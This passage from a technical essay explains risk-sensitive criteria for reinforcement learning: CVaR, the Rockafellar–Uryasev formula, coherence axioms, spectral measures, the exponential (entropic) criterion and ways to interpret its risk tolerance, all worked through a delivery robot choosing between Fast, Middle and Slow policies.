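| 20% | 75 | 87.6 | 75 | Middle |
| 5% | 0 | 80.2 | 75 | Middle |
| 1% | −400 | 41 | 75 | Slow |

The choice changes from Fast to Middle at an α of about 0.45, and from Middle to Slow at about 0.033.

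*Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Théate and Ernst, 2022) defines CVaR as the mean of all returns at or below the VaR. This common shortcut is correct when returns vary continuously, but it fails here because the robot's returns take only two values. Fast's VaR at 5 per cent is 100 and every delivery returns 100 or less, so the shortcut gives the ordinary mean, 95. A programmer who used it would choose Fast, whereas the correct calculation gives Middle. Acerbi and Tasche's definition avoids the error by including only enough of the deliveries that return exactly the VaR to make up the fraction α.

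### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

CVaR owes much of its popularity to a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, derived for investment losses. For returns, it becomes

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_\tau \Big\{ \tau - \frac{1}{\alpha} E\big[\max(\tau - R,\, 0)\big] \Big\}$$

The formula starts with a threshold τ and subtracts the average shortfall below τ, multiplied by 1/α. Raising τ by one unit adds 1 to the first term and P(R < τ)/α to the penalty. The result therefore increases with τ until a fraction α of the returns lies below τ, which happens at the VaR.

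For Fast at 5 per cent, τ = 0 gives 0 − 20 × 0.01 × 400 = −80, and τ = 100 gives 100 − 20 × 0.01 × 500 = 0. At τ = 110, ordinary deliveries also fall short of τ, and the result is −190. The maximum is 0, the same CVaR as before, and it occurs at τ = 100, which is the VaR.

With this formula, a computer can find CVaR without first finding VaR, and can average over sampled outcomes instead of computing the exact expectation. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that choosing a portfolio then reduces to linear programming, for which fast solvers exist. Their first paper assumed that losses vary continuously. A later one, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers discrete distributions, such as the robot's.

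The formula also connects CVaR to the shortfall penalty, which lowers the score of any return below a fixed threshold T. For a fixed τ, the formula penalises returns below τ in the same way, but τ is set by the optimisation, and returns above it add nothing extra to the score. Because the right τ depends on the policy and the best policy depends on τ, an agent cannot in general maximise CVaR step by step as it does the mean.

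### Papers that count from the other end

"CVaR at 95 per cent" and "CVaR at 5 per cent" often mean the same thing. Researchers in finance usually work with losses, so the worst outcomes are the largest values, and they quote a confidence level. Rockafellar and Uryasev's level of 0.95 refers to the worst 5 per cent of losses. In *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), α is also a confidence level, and the tail has probability 1 − α. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same convention but writes the level as φ. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) also uses costs, but its α is the worst fraction.

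A single paper can use both conventions. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first defines CVaR as the mean of the worst fraction α of costs, then gives a weighting that averages over the worst 1 − α. At α = 0.05, the definition averages over the worst 5% of costs, while the weighting averages over the worst 95%.

Confusing the worst fraction with the confidence level can remove all the caution. If an engineer enters 0.95 in software that expects the worst fraction, Fast scores 94.7 and Middle 89.5, so the robot chooses Fast. Setting the parameter very close to 1 shows which one the software uses. The result will be close to the mean if the parameter is the worst fraction, and close to the worst case if it is a confidence level.

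### The same number as a worst model

CVaR has a second reading that doesn't mention tails. Suppose an adversary may change the probabilities in the model, subject to the rule that no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as likely as before. CVaR is the mean return under the worst model the adversary can produce:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \min_{Q} E_Q[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(\omega) \le \frac{P(\omega)}{\alpha} \ \text{for every outcome } \omega$$

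At the 5 per cent level, the adversary can multiply a probability by at most 20. It raises Fast's accident probability from 1 to 20 per cent, and the mean falls to 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0. It raises Middle's from 0.1 to 2 per cent, and the mean falls to 80.2. These two means are the CVaRs in the table.

A fleet manager may find this easier to use than a tail fraction. Fast is the best policy if the accident rates could be at most 2.2 times the estimates, Middle is best if they could be up to about 31 times the estimates, and Slow is best beyond that. Someone who has estimated accident rates before can judge whether a threefold error is plausible, but is less likely to have a view on whether to average over the worst 45 or the worst 30 per cent of deliveries.

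The factor is a crude safeguard against a wrong model, though. It is the same for every policy, even if Fast's crash rate comes from a short trial and Middle's from years of operation. It also leaves a crash rate of zero at zero, so Slow scores 75 at every α even if it can actually crash.

In a problem with many steps, the factor applies to a whole sequence of events. An episode on the Windy Cliff can last 30 steps, and a factor of 20 spread evenly over 30 steps is about 1.105 per step. The adversary could then raise a gust's modelled probability from 0.1 to only about 0.11 at each step. It could instead apply the whole factor to one or two critical moves, but a small error that recurs at every step can compound to more than the factor allows. An α that seems to allow for a twentyfold error therefore allows for a much smaller one when the error is in the probability of a gust at every step.

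### The coherence axioms

The worst-model reading applies to a whole family of criteria. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have and called measures with all four coherent. They stated the properties for risk, where lower is better. The table restates them for a score C, where higher is better.

| Axiom | Formula | Meaning for an agent |
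|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If R ≥ R′ in every outcome, C(R) ≥ C(R′) | A policy that does at least as well whatever happens never scores lower |
| Translation invariance | C(R + c) = C(R) + c | A fixed fee or bonus changes every score equally and leaves the choice alone |
| Positive homogeneity | C(kR) = kC(R) for k ≥ 0 | Counting in pence instead of pounds does not change the choice |
| Subadditivity of risk | C(R + R′) ≥ C(R) + C(R′) | Running two robots together scores at least as well as the sum of their separate scores |

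Majumdar and Pavone explain the axioms through an imaginary certification agency that demands a deposit to cover any costs a robot may cause. If the costs double because the currency changes, the deposit should double too. If one robot's good luck can offset another's bad luck, the deposit for both together shouldn't exceed the sum of their separate deposits.

VaR breaks the last axiom. With α = 1.5 per cent, a robot on the Fast policy has a VaR of 100, because its accident probability of 1 per cent is below α. For two independent robots, the chance that at least one crashes is 1.99 per cent, so the VaR of their combined return is −300, far below the sum of their separate VaRs, 200. An operator who checked each robot separately would conclude that the pair was safe. The CVaR of each robot is about −233, and that of the pair is about −303, which is above the sum of the separate CVaRs, −467.

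CVaR satisfies all four axioms, as do the mean and the worst case. The entropic value at risk (EVaR), a lower bound on CVaR derived from the exponential criterion, is also coherent, but the exponential criterion fails positive homogeneity and subadditivity. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that every coherent measure equals the mean under the worst model in some set of models, but the axioms don't determine which set.

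Acerbi and Tasche refuse to call a statistic that breaks the axioms a risk measure, and compare using such a statistic to measuring temperature with a barometer. That seems too strict for an agent. Positive homogeneity means that a loss ten times as large counts as exactly ten times as bad, which is wrong for a company that can survive a loss of 400 but not one of 4,000. Majumdar and Pavone question subadditivity in low-level control. One cost might penalise a humanoid robot for tilting its torso and another for letting its gaze wander. The robot cannot do the balancing and gaze tasks separately, so it is unclear what the sum of their separate risks would mean.

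Two further axioms are comonotone additivity and law invariance. Comonotone additivity rules out any credit for diversification when two costs always rise and fall together. Law invariance requires two policies with the same distribution of costs to have the same score. This is natural for money, but it means that policies that harm different people get the same score if their recorded costs have the same distribution.

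### Why a variance penalty can reject a free gain

The mean-variance score, E[R] − λVar[R], violates the most basic of these axioms, monotonicity. Suppose one action always returns 0, while another returns 100 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The second action never returns less than the first. Its mean is 10 and its variance is 900, so at λ = 0.02 it scores 10 − 18 = −8, which is lower than the first action's score of 0.

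An agent with this criterion would accept a certain loss to avoid a free chance of a prize. Reducing λ below about 0.011 fixes this case, but larger prizes cause the same problem at smaller values of λ. CVaR never ranks the free chance below 0, but it scores the two actions equally for any α up to 0.9, because the worst outcomes are all 0. An agent that maximises CVaR may therefore also pass up the gain unless it breaks ties by the mean.

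Variance is a less misleading measure of risk when returns follow a normal distribution, because the distribution is symmetric and good outcomes spread as widely as bad ones. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that minimising variance, VaR or CVaR then selects the same portfolio, provided that the confidence level is at least 0.5 and the investor's minimum average return is a binding constraint. Returns like the robot's, with a rare and heavy loss, are far from normal.

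### Mixtures of tails

CVaR at 5 per cent gives no weight to the best 95 per cent of outcomes, so it can favour a policy that makes almost every episode much worse in return for a slightly better tail. Mixing CVaRs at several levels is one solution:

$$C(R) = \int_0^1 \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)\, \nu(d\alpha)$$

Here ν is a set of weights that add up to 1. These mixtures, called spectral risk measures, never give a better part of the distribution more weight than a worse part. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that spectral risk measures satisfy all six axioms and that no other measures do.

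The simplest mixture uses two levels, one of which can be the mean, since that is CVaR at α = 1. Théate and Ernst use a weighted sum of this kind to choose their agent's actions, aiming to cover the whole range between maximising the mean and minimising risk. With three-quarters of the weight on the mean and a quarter on CVaR at 1 per cent, Fast scores about −29, Middle 77 and Slow 75, so the mixture selects Middle, whereas CVaR at 1 per cent alone selects Slow.

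A mixture lets the designer account for both disasters and ordinary performance, but someone must justify the weights as well as the level. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the measure from how people judge risk in the application, and report first steps towards a method. Such a measure would describe the attitudes of the people studied, who may not be the people the robot endangers.

### Is α easy to interpret?

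Delage (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*, lists "Easy to interpret" as an advantage of criteria applied to the whole return, including VaR and CVaR. That is fair for a single known distribution, since most people can understand the average of the worst 5 per cent, but it is hard to decide which set of outcomes the 5 per cent should be taken from.

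A company could apply CVaR at 1 per cent to each delivery or to the total of 1,000 deliveries. If the deliveries are independent, the results are roughly as follows.

| CVaR at 1% of | Fast | Middle | Slow | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One delivery | −400 | 41 | 75 | Slow |
| The total of 1,000 deliveries | 90,400 | 87,800 | 75,000 | Fast |

The same α can therefore select the safest policy or the most dangerous one, depending on how many deliveries are totalled. In the worst 1 per cent of batches, Fast has about 19 accidents instead of its usual 10, and Middle has between four and five instead of one. The extra accidents lower Fast's total by about 4,600 and Middle's by about 1,700, but Fast stays ahead because its mean total is about 5,500 higher. As the number of deliveries increases, Fast's lead in the mean grows in proportion to that number, while the effect of luck grows only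 with its square root. For a large enough total, CVaR at almost any α therefore selects the same policy as the mean.

Both rows are correct. The total, like a threshold on a day's return, is a reasonable measure for the operator's finances but does not protect pedestrians. The operator should therefore decide whose bad outcomes the tail covers before choosing the tail's size.

The second row also depends on accidents being independent across deliveries. If Fast's accident rate is equally likely to be 0.002 or 0.018, and is the same for all 1,000 deliveries, nearly all of the worst 1 per cent of batches occur at the higher rate. Those batches average about 29 accidents, which lowers Fast's CVaR to about 85,500. If Middle's rate is known exactly, Middle now ranks first, although Fast's mean has not changed.

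Research papers apply CVaR to different quantities. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* applies it to the cost of a single step after the process has reached a steady state. *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* adds up a CVaR penalty for each investment period, and notes that the sum is not the CVaR of the final loss. An α of 5 per cent chosen for one of these quantities can't be carried over to the other, or to the return of a whole episode.

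### Choosing between 5 and 1 per cent

Common practice is a weak guide to choosing α. Rockafellar and Uryasev report that users of CVaR commonly considered confidence levels of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, which correspond to α of 10, 5 and 1 per cent, and Théate and Ernst put the tail between 0 and 10 per cent. Neither paper gives a reason alongside these figures. The mathematics doesn't settle the choice either, because it works for any α between 0 and 1. For the robot, the usual range includes both Middle and Slow.

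A tolerance for failure can justify a choice of α. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025), which concerns four-legged walking robots, replaces a limit on the probability of failure, P(R ≤ T), with a stricter limit on CVaR. If CVaR at level α is above T, then P(R ≤ T) is below α, because otherwise the worst fraction α of returns would all be at T or lower, and so would their average. An operator who accepts a failure probability of at most δ can therefore set α = δ and require the CVaR to be above T.

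The substitute is strict because it also counts how bad the failures are. With T = 0 and δ = 1 per cent, Fast meets the probability limit but has a CVaR of −400, so only Middle and Slow qualify, and Middle has the higher mean. With δ = 0.1 per cent, Middle also meets the probability limit but fails the CVaR test, which leaves only Slow.

This gives α a meaning only when CVaR is a constraint. When the agent maximises CVaR instead, α is not an accident rate that anyone has accepted. For example, maximising CVaR at 5 per cent gives Middle, which has one accident in a thousand deliveries, and maximising it at 50 per cent gives Fast, which has one in a hundred. The choice of α then needs a different justification, either the worst-model reading or a comparison of the policies that different values produce.

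When α is applied to each of the robot's deliveries, any value from about 3.3 to 45 per cent selects Middle, so choosing between 5 and 10 per cent makes no difference. Lowering α from 5 to 1 per cent changes the selection from Middle to Slow. The operator can judge that change without an opinion about α by comparing its cost with the harm it prevents, as under HSE's guidance.

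## What the risk parameter of the exponential criterion means

An operator cannot describe the parameter β of the exponential criterion as simply as α, which is a fraction of the outcomes. The risk tolerance, ρ = 1/|β|, is easier to work with because it is an amount of return. A smaller ρ makes the agent more cautious. Economists, engineers and decision analysts have suggested several ways to interpret ρ, but they lead to very different values of ρ for the delivery robot.

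### The entropic risk measure

Researchers also call the exponential criterion the entropic risk measure. In terms of ρ, it is

$$\mathrm{CE}_\rho(R) = -\rho \,\log E\big[e^{-R/\rho}\big]$$

The formula turns each return into a penalty, $e^{-R/\rho}$, which grows exponentially as the return falls. It averages the penalties and converts the average back into a return, called the certainty equivalent (CE). This is the guaranteed return that the criterion rates as equal to the gamble. For Fast at ρ = 100, an ordinary delivery has a penalty of 0.37 and an accident has a penalty of 54.6. The average is 0.99 × 0.37 + 0.01 × 54.6, or about 0.91, and more than half of it comes from accidents. Converting it back gives a CE of 9.4, far below the mean return of 95.

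| ρ | β | Fast | Middle | Slow | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 0 | 95 | 89.5 | 75 | Fast |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 93.5 | 89.4 | 75 | Fast |
| 200 | −0.005 | 78.8 | 87.9 | 75 | Middle |
| 100 | −0.01 | 9.4 | 77.5 | 75 | Middle |
| 50 | −0.02 | −170 | −57 | 75 | Slow |
| close to 0 | towards −∞ | −400 | −400 | 75 | Slow |

As ρ falls, the choice changes from Fast to Middle at about 345 and from Middle to Slow at about 95. So the fleet manager who could not tell β = −0.001 from β = −0.01 was choosing between ten accidents per thousand deliveries and one accident per thousand.

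The first and last rows show the two limits. When ρ is much larger than any return, the exponential curve is almost straight over the range of returns, and the CE approaches the mean. When ρ is very small, the penalty for the lowest return far outweighs all the others, and the CE approaches the worst case.

Near the first limit, the criterion is almost a variance penalty. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, give the expansion, which in terms of ρ reads

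$$\mathrm{CE}_\rho(R) \approx E[R] - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[R]}{2\rho}$$

This is the mean-variance score with λ = 1/(2ρ). SmartOrg's *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021), a textbook by McNamee and Celona, recommends it as a quick estimate, but warns that the exponential function itself is normally adequate only when no outcome is much larger than ρ. For Fast at ρ = 1,000, the estimate is 93.8 and the exact figure is 93.5. At ρ = 100, where the loss from an accident is four times ρ, the estimate is 82.6 and the exact figure is 9.4. Under the estimate, the two changes of policy would occur at ρ = 204 and ρ = 8.

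### Units, shifts and sums

The exponent R/ρ has to be a pure number, so ρ has the same units as the return. If the rewards are in pounds, ρ is in pounds. Suppose the operator chooses ρ = 500, which selects Fast, and a programmer then multiplies every reward by ten without changing ρ. The agent now behaves as it would have with ρ = 50 before the change, and selects Slow. Multiplying ρ by ten as well restores the original choice.

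Marthe and colleagues point out that designers of MDPs typically normalise rewards, which makes this less of a problem than in finance, where currencies differ. Normalising keeps β within a familiar numerical range but hides what a unit of reward is worth. If a unit stands for £400 in one project and £40,000 in another, then β = −1 means a risk tolerance of £400 in the first and £40,000 in the second. A published β is therefore of little use to readers who don't know the scale of the rewards.

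Adding a fixed amount to every return adds the same amount to the certainty equivalent (CE). SmartOrg's textbook calls this the Delta property and notes that anyone who accepts it must have an exponential or linear utility function. Such an agent is equally cautious however much it has already won or lost. For example, a robot that crashed in the morning takes the same care in the afternoon, whereas an agent with a threshold may gamble or stop caring. The Delta property also allows a computer to optimise the criterion one step at a time.

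If two returns are independent, the average penalty for their total is the product of their separate average penalties, so the CE of the total is the sum of their CEs. A robot with ρ = 100 therefore chooses Middle whether the operator scores one delivery or the total of a thousand. A robot using CVaR at 1 per cent chose Slow for one delivery and Fast for the total.

This saves the operator from choosing a period, but it can give a strange answer. Over 10,000 deliveries, Fast earns about 950,000 with a standard deviation of about 5,000, and Middle earns about 895,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,550. Fast almost always earns more, yet the criterion at ρ = 100 gives its total a CE of 94,000 and Middle's total a CE of 775,000. Nobody who cared only about the total would prefer Middle, so ρ = 100 cannot describe the finances of a company that makes 10,000 deliveries.

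### The largest gamble one would accept

The usual way to find a person's ρ is to ask about a simple bet. Decision Science News' *Risk tolerance* describes one from Bob Clemen, in which the person has an equal chance of winning $x$ or losing $x/2$. The person gives the largest $x$ at which they would still play, and that $x$ is approximately ρ.

The reason is a short piece of algebra. Someone with an exponential utility function is indifferent when the average penalty of the bet equals the penalty of not playing, which is 1:

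$$\tfrac12 e^{-x/\rho} + \tfrac12 e^{x/(2\rho)} = 1$$

Writing $y$ for $e^{x/(2\rho)}$ turns this into $y^3 - 2y^2 + 1 = 0$, which factors into $(y-1)(y^2-y-1) = 0$. The root $y = 1$ means not betting at all. The other positive root is the golden ratio, 1.618, so $x = 2\rho\log 1.618$, or 0.96ρ. Using the answer $x$ as an estimate of ρ gives a value about 4 per cent too small.

SmartOrg's book has a second question, about a gamble with a three-in-four chance of winning $x$ and a one-in-four chance of losing $x$. The same method gives $x = \rho \log 3$, or 1.10ρ, so using $x$ as the estimate of ρ makes it about 10 per cent too large. Neither error matters much compared with the difficulty of answering the questions.

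For the robot, the boundary at ρ = 345 corresponds to a bet with an even chance of winning 332 or losing 166, and the boundary at ρ = 95 to a bet with an even chance of winning 92 or losing 46. An operator who would take the first bet should run Fast, and one who would refuse both should run Slow.

In the 1970s, Ronald Howard assessed the risk tolerances of three large oil and chemical companies at $150 million, $1 billion and $2 billion. According to a table in SmartOrg's book, their equity (assets minus debts, on their books) was $1 billion, $6.5 billion and $12 billion. Howard suggested one-sixth of equity as a starting point for other companies. McNamee and Celona added one-fifth of market value and, for companies that take moderate risks, a figure about equal to net income.

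These rules are based on three companies at an unusual time, when all three had market values below their stated equity, as Bickel (2006) notes in *Some Determinants of Corporate Risk Aversion*. When he wrote, a typical large American company had a market value more than three times its stated equity, so the rules no longer agreed. For ExxonMobil in 2005, a fifth of market value gave a risk tolerance of $70.4 billion, while a sixth of equity gave $18.5 billion. A third rule, for the exploration units of oil companies, sets ρ at a quarter of the annual exploration budget, which came to $241 million.

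Researchers also disagree about whether managers are the right people to ask. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, derives a company's risk tolerance from its shareholders' preferences. A shareholder who has a personal risk tolerance of $100,000 and owns $10,000 of shares in a $10 billion company bears only a millionth of its gains and losses, and would therefore want the company to act as if its risk tolerance were $100 billion. Smith concludes that a company with reasonably diversified shareholders should have a ρ at least as large as its own value. He can reproduce Howard's one-sixth only by assuming that shareholders are extremely risk-averse and have a large part of their wealth in the company, as some managers do.

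Bickel examined whether the lower figures could be justified by the costs that volatility imposes on a company, such as customers lost when bankruptcy looms, expensive borrowing and the extra pay that risk-averse executives demand. Lost customers and borrowing costs justified very little caution, while executive pay partly supported the rule based on market value. He regards a company's utility function as a shortcut for modelling costs that the analyst left out. This is an argument for including such costs in a learning agent's reward where possible.

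The robot's operator can ignore most of this dispute. Under the one-sixth rule, a company with a ρ of 345 would have equity of about £2,000. Any larger company should run Fast if it considers only its own money, and Smith's argument strengthens that conclusion. If Middle still seems right, the reason must be harm to other people, and the operator can't learn how much that harm matters by asking which bets the company would accept.

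### Small bets and large ones

In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin raised an objection to inferring attitudes to large risks from small ones. The exponential function shows it clearly. Suppose someone refuses an even chance of gaining $110 or losing $100, which many people would. Their ρ can then be at most about $1,100. An exponential utility function has a ceiling, so no gain, however large, can add more than a fixed amount of utility. In an even bet, a loss outweighs any possible gain once it exceeds

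$$L = \rho \log 2 \approx 0.69\rho$$

Someone with a ρ of $1,100 would therefore refuse a coin flip between losing $765 and winning $1 billion. Hardly anyone is that cautious. Rabin's own argument covers any concave utility of wealth, not just the exponential, provided the person would refuse the small bet over a wide enough range of wealth.

Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, summarises a reply by Cox and Sadiraj, who argue that the problem affects utility functions defined on a person's total wealth but not those defined on income. An agent's return resembles income, but the reply doesn't solve the problem for the exponential. The argument only works if the utility curve can bend sharply near zero and straighten out further away. The exponential has only one parameter, so once a small bet has fixed ρ, the absurd refusal follows whether the outcomes are wealth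 or income.

Rabin suspected loss aversion, meaning that people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, even when both are small. SmartOrg's book describes something similar in interviews, where people get "unduly alarmed by numbers with a negative sign". The book suggests combining the bet with a sure payment, which shifts the outcomes relative to zero, and asking again.

Switching to another theory of choice does not automatically avoid the problem either. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to general alternatives to expected utility.

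Someone setting ρ should therefore ask about bets with stakes as large as the agent's real losses. A manager who refuses an even chance of winning £20 or losing £10 appears to have a ρ below £21, and a robot using that value would move very slowly. For this robot, it is better to ask whether the company would accept an even chance of winning £800 or losing £400, because an accident costs £400. A company that accepts has a ρ above £830.

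Even careful questioning about risk tolerance gives inconsistent answers. The president of Positronics, the example company in SmartOrg's textbook, tries all the methods and gets values that vary considerably. His analysts then recalculate the decision for a range of risk tolerances ρ. The curve they fitted to his answers has a ρ of about $1 million, and the best bid stays at $500,000 for any ρ down to about $120,000, so he does not need a more exact figure.

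### A bound on the probability of failure

If the operator has already chosen a threshold T, the CE gives a limit on the chance of falling to it. A return of T or less has a penalty of at least $e^{-T/\rho}$. Penalties are never negative, so the average penalty is at least that amount multiplied by P(R ≤ T). The average penalty also equals $e^{-\mathrm{CE}/\rho}$, by the definition of the CE. Dividing gives

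$$P(R \le T) \;\le\; \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\mathrm{CE}_\rho(R) - T}{\rho}\Big)$$

This is Chernoff's bound, a standard tool of probability theory. In this reading, ρ is a unit of safety margin, and each additional ρ between the threshold T and the CE divides the largest possible failure probability by 2.7. The CE must be 4.6ρ above T to guarantee at most a 1 per cent chance of failure, and 6.9ρ above T for 0.1 per cent.

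The guarantee always holds but can be very weak. At ρ = 100, Middle's CE is 77.5, which bounds its failure probability at 0.8 per cent for T = −400 and 46 per cent for T = 0. The true probability is 0.1 per cent in both cases. Lowering ρ to 50 reduces the bound for T = −400 to 0.106 per cent, but the best bound any ρ can give for T = 0 is 45 per cent. An operator who required a guaranteed failure probability of at most 1 per cent at T = 0 would have to choose Slow, even though Middle's true failure probability is a tenth of that limit.

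For one Middle delivery at T = 0, the bound is 450 times the actual probability because the return jumps from 90 to −400 with nothing in between. Marthe and colleagues note that the bound is tighter when the reward signal is rich and the distribution has light tails. The total return of 1,000 Fast deliveries is closer to that case. The probability that it is 90,000 or less, which takes at least 20 accidents, is about 0.33 per cent. The best bound is 2 per cent, at a ρ of about 710, which is about six times the actual probability.

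Such a bound can therefore suggest a value of ρ to try when the return is the sum of many small events. When the danger is a rare crash, counting crashes is better.

### Distorted probabilities

Another way to interpret ρ is to look at how much each outcome contributes to the average penalty. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and return $R_i$, its share is

$$q_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{-R_i/\rho}}{E[e^{-R/\rho}]}$$

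The shares add up to 1, so they look like probabilities. At ρ = 100, accidents have a 60 per cent share under Fast, where their true probability is 1 per cent. Under Middle, their share is 12 per cent and their true probability is 0.1 per cent.

These shares show how much a small change in each outcome would change the CE. Fast's CE would rise by 60p if an accident cost £1 less, and by 40p if every ordinary delivery earned £1 more. An agent with this ρ would therefore give up about £1.50 on each of 99 ordinary deliveries to save £1 on the hundredth, which has the accident.

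A risk-neutral agent would give Fast a score equal to its CE, 9.4, if it used an accident rate of 18 per cent. The corresponding rate for Middle is 2.6 per cent. With an accident rate of 60 per cent, Fast's mean is −200, not 9.4. Anyone who uses Fast to explain ρ to a manager should make clear whether they are quoting the 18 or the 60 per cent rate.

CVaR also overweights accidents, but by at most a factor of 1/α, whereas the exponential weight grows with the size of the loss. Each extra ρ of loss counts about as much as making the accident 2.7 times as likely, and an extra 2.3ρ about as much as making it ten times as likely. The manager could therefore be asked instead how much worse an accident would have to be before it was as bad as having ten times as many accidents of the present kind. At ρ = 100, the answer is 230, so one accident with a return of −630 would be about as bad as ten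 at −400. Few people would agree with that, since the total loss from the ten is far larger. A manager who finds it absurd has a good reason to reject ρ = 100 for this robot, even if they like the policy it selects.

The agent is also very sensitive to errors in its estimate of the return from an accident. If the true return is −500, an agent with ρ = 100 makes about the same mistake as if it had underestimated the accident rate by a factor of 2.7.

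### A price on doubting the model

The shares $q_i$ also appear when the agent allows for the possibility that its model is wrong. CVaR corresponds to an adversary who may change the model's probabilities up to a fixed factor. The exponential criterion corresponds to one who may change them as much as it likes but has to pay for the change. The payment depends on relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution, Q, is from another, P:

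$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = E_Q\Big[\log\frac{Q}{P}\Big]$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Noorani and colleagues build on a known result, which in terms of ρ is

$$\mathrm{CE}_\rho(R) = \min_Q \big\{ E_Q[R] + \rho\, D(Q\,\|\,P) \big\}$$

To see why, let Q\* be the distribution with the probabilities $q_i$. Its definition gives log(Q\*/P) = (CE − R)/ρ in every outcome. Splitting log(Q/P) into log(Q/Q\*) and log(Q\*/P), and averaging over Q, leads to

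$$E_Q[R] + \rho\, D(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathrm{CE}_\rho(R) + \rho\, D(Q\,\|\,Q^*)$$

The last term is never negative, and it is zero when Q is Q\*. The minimum is therefore the CE, and Q\* is the worst model.

For Fast at ρ = 100, the adversary raises the accident probability to 60 per cent, which lowers the mean to −200. The relative entropy is 2.09, so the penalty is 209, and adding it to the mean gives the CE of 9.4. In this reading, ρ is the penalty per unit of relative entropy. A low ρ lets the adversary change the model drastically, while a very high ρ makes it keep the model almost unchanged.

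The formula also guarantees that the true mean is at least CE − ρε if the true model is within relative entropy ε of the estimated one. Suppose Middle's real accident rate is 1 per cent, ten times the estimate. The relative entropy is then 0.014, and at ρ = 100 the mean is guaranteed to be at least 76.1. The actual mean is 85.1. As with CVaR, an outcome with zero probability in the estimated model stays impossible, because giving it any probability would make the relative entropy infinite. The criterion therefore allows for no error in the model of Slow. Experiments are needed to show whether an agent trained this way copes with the errors in real simulators.

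Relative entropy is probably about as unfamiliar to a fleet manager as β. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who used this formula to describe people who distrust their own models, found a way to express relative entropy in terms of evidence. Suppose a statistician receives a record of a given length, which came from either the estimated model or the worst one, and picks whichever model makes the record more likely. The detection error probability is the statistician's chance of being wrong, averaged equally over the two models.

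If the detection error probability is close to 50 per cent, the record is hardly enough to distinguish the two models, and it is reasonable to worry about the worse one. If the probability is close to zero, the record would almost certainly have been enough to rule out the worse model, and guarding against that model is excessive. Hansen and Sargent therefore choose a detection error probability that seems reasonable and work back to the corresponding risk parameter.

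Suppose the operator has a record of 1,000 Middle deliveries and wants a detection error of 10 per cent. The estimated model predicts one accident on average. If the worst model has an accident rate of 0.5 per cent, it predicts five, and the statistician chooses the worst model when the record contains three or more accidents. A record from the estimated model contains three or more about 8 per cent of the time, and a record from the worst model contains two or fewer about 12 per cent of the time. The detection error, which is the average of these two rates, is therefore 10 per cent. The adversary chooses an accident rate of 0.5 per cent when ρ is about 300.

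The same calculation for 1,000 Fast deliveries gives a worst accident rate of about 2 per cent and a ρ of roughly 700. Accidents are more common under Fast, so the record gives their rate with a smaller relative error. Middle is the best policy at ρ = 300, but Fast is best at ρ = 700. At ρ = 300, the adversary also sets Fast's accident rate at 5 per cent, or 50 accidents in 1,000 deliveries, which such a record would have ruled out. So one ρ cannot express an equally reasonable doubt about both policies when their records are equally long.

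The calibrated ρ also rises as data accumulate, and after 10,000 Middle deliveries it too would be about 700. This makes sense if the operator is worried about not knowing the accident rate, but the calibration doesn't help an operator who knows the rate exactly and still minds the accidents.

### Indices of riskiness

Economists have also tried to measure how risky a gamble is without reference to any particular person's preferences. Aumann and Serrano proposed an index in 2008 that amounts to a critical value of ρ. For a gamble $g$ with a positive mean and some possible losses, the index is the positive number $R_{AS}$ that solves

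$$E\big[e^{-g/R_{AS}}\big] = 1$$

At ρ = $R_{AS}$, the CE of the gamble is zero. An exponential agent accepts the gamble if its ρ is larger than this and rejects it if its ρ is smaller. $R_{AS}$ is about 96 for Fast and 60 for Middle. The index does not apply to Slow, because Slow has no possible losses.

Hart (2011), in *Comparing Risks by Acceptance and Rejection*, shows that a much wider class of utility functions gives the same ranking. Gamble A's index is no higher than gamble B's exactly when every utility function in the class that rejects A at all levels of wealth also rejects B at all levels of wealth. The paper's ρ measures risk aversion and is the reciprocal of the ρ used here.

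An operator can use the index to infer ρ from past decisions. If the company has accepted ventures with an index of 300 and refused ones with an index of 500, its ρ is between 300 and 500. The operator can't use the index to choose between policies, however, because it compares each policy only with staying in the depot. It is a coincidence that Fast's index is close to 95, the ρ at which Slow overtakes Middle.

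Foster and Hart (2007), in *An Operational Measure of Riskiness*, took a different route, which leads to a logarithm instead of an exponential. Their measure is the level of wealth $R_{FH}$ that solves

$$E\Big[\log\Big(1 + \frac{g}{R_{FH}}\Big)\Big] = 0$$

"Operational" means that a person can use the number to decide which gambles to accept, without needing a utility function. Someone who faces a series of gambles is guaranteed to avoid bankruptcy if, and only if, they never accept one whose riskiness exceeds their current wealth. None of the other readings gives as clear a guarantee.

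The measure gives little guidance for the robot. To six decimal places, it is 400 for both Fast and Middle, which is the largest possible loss. An operator with £401 may therefore run Fast without breaking the rule, and the rule doesn't help a richer operator decide whether Middle would be better. *The Foster-Hart measure of riskiness for general gambles* (2015) shows that the measure equals the largest possible loss for many continuous gambles, and is close to it for many discrete gambles with a large number of values.

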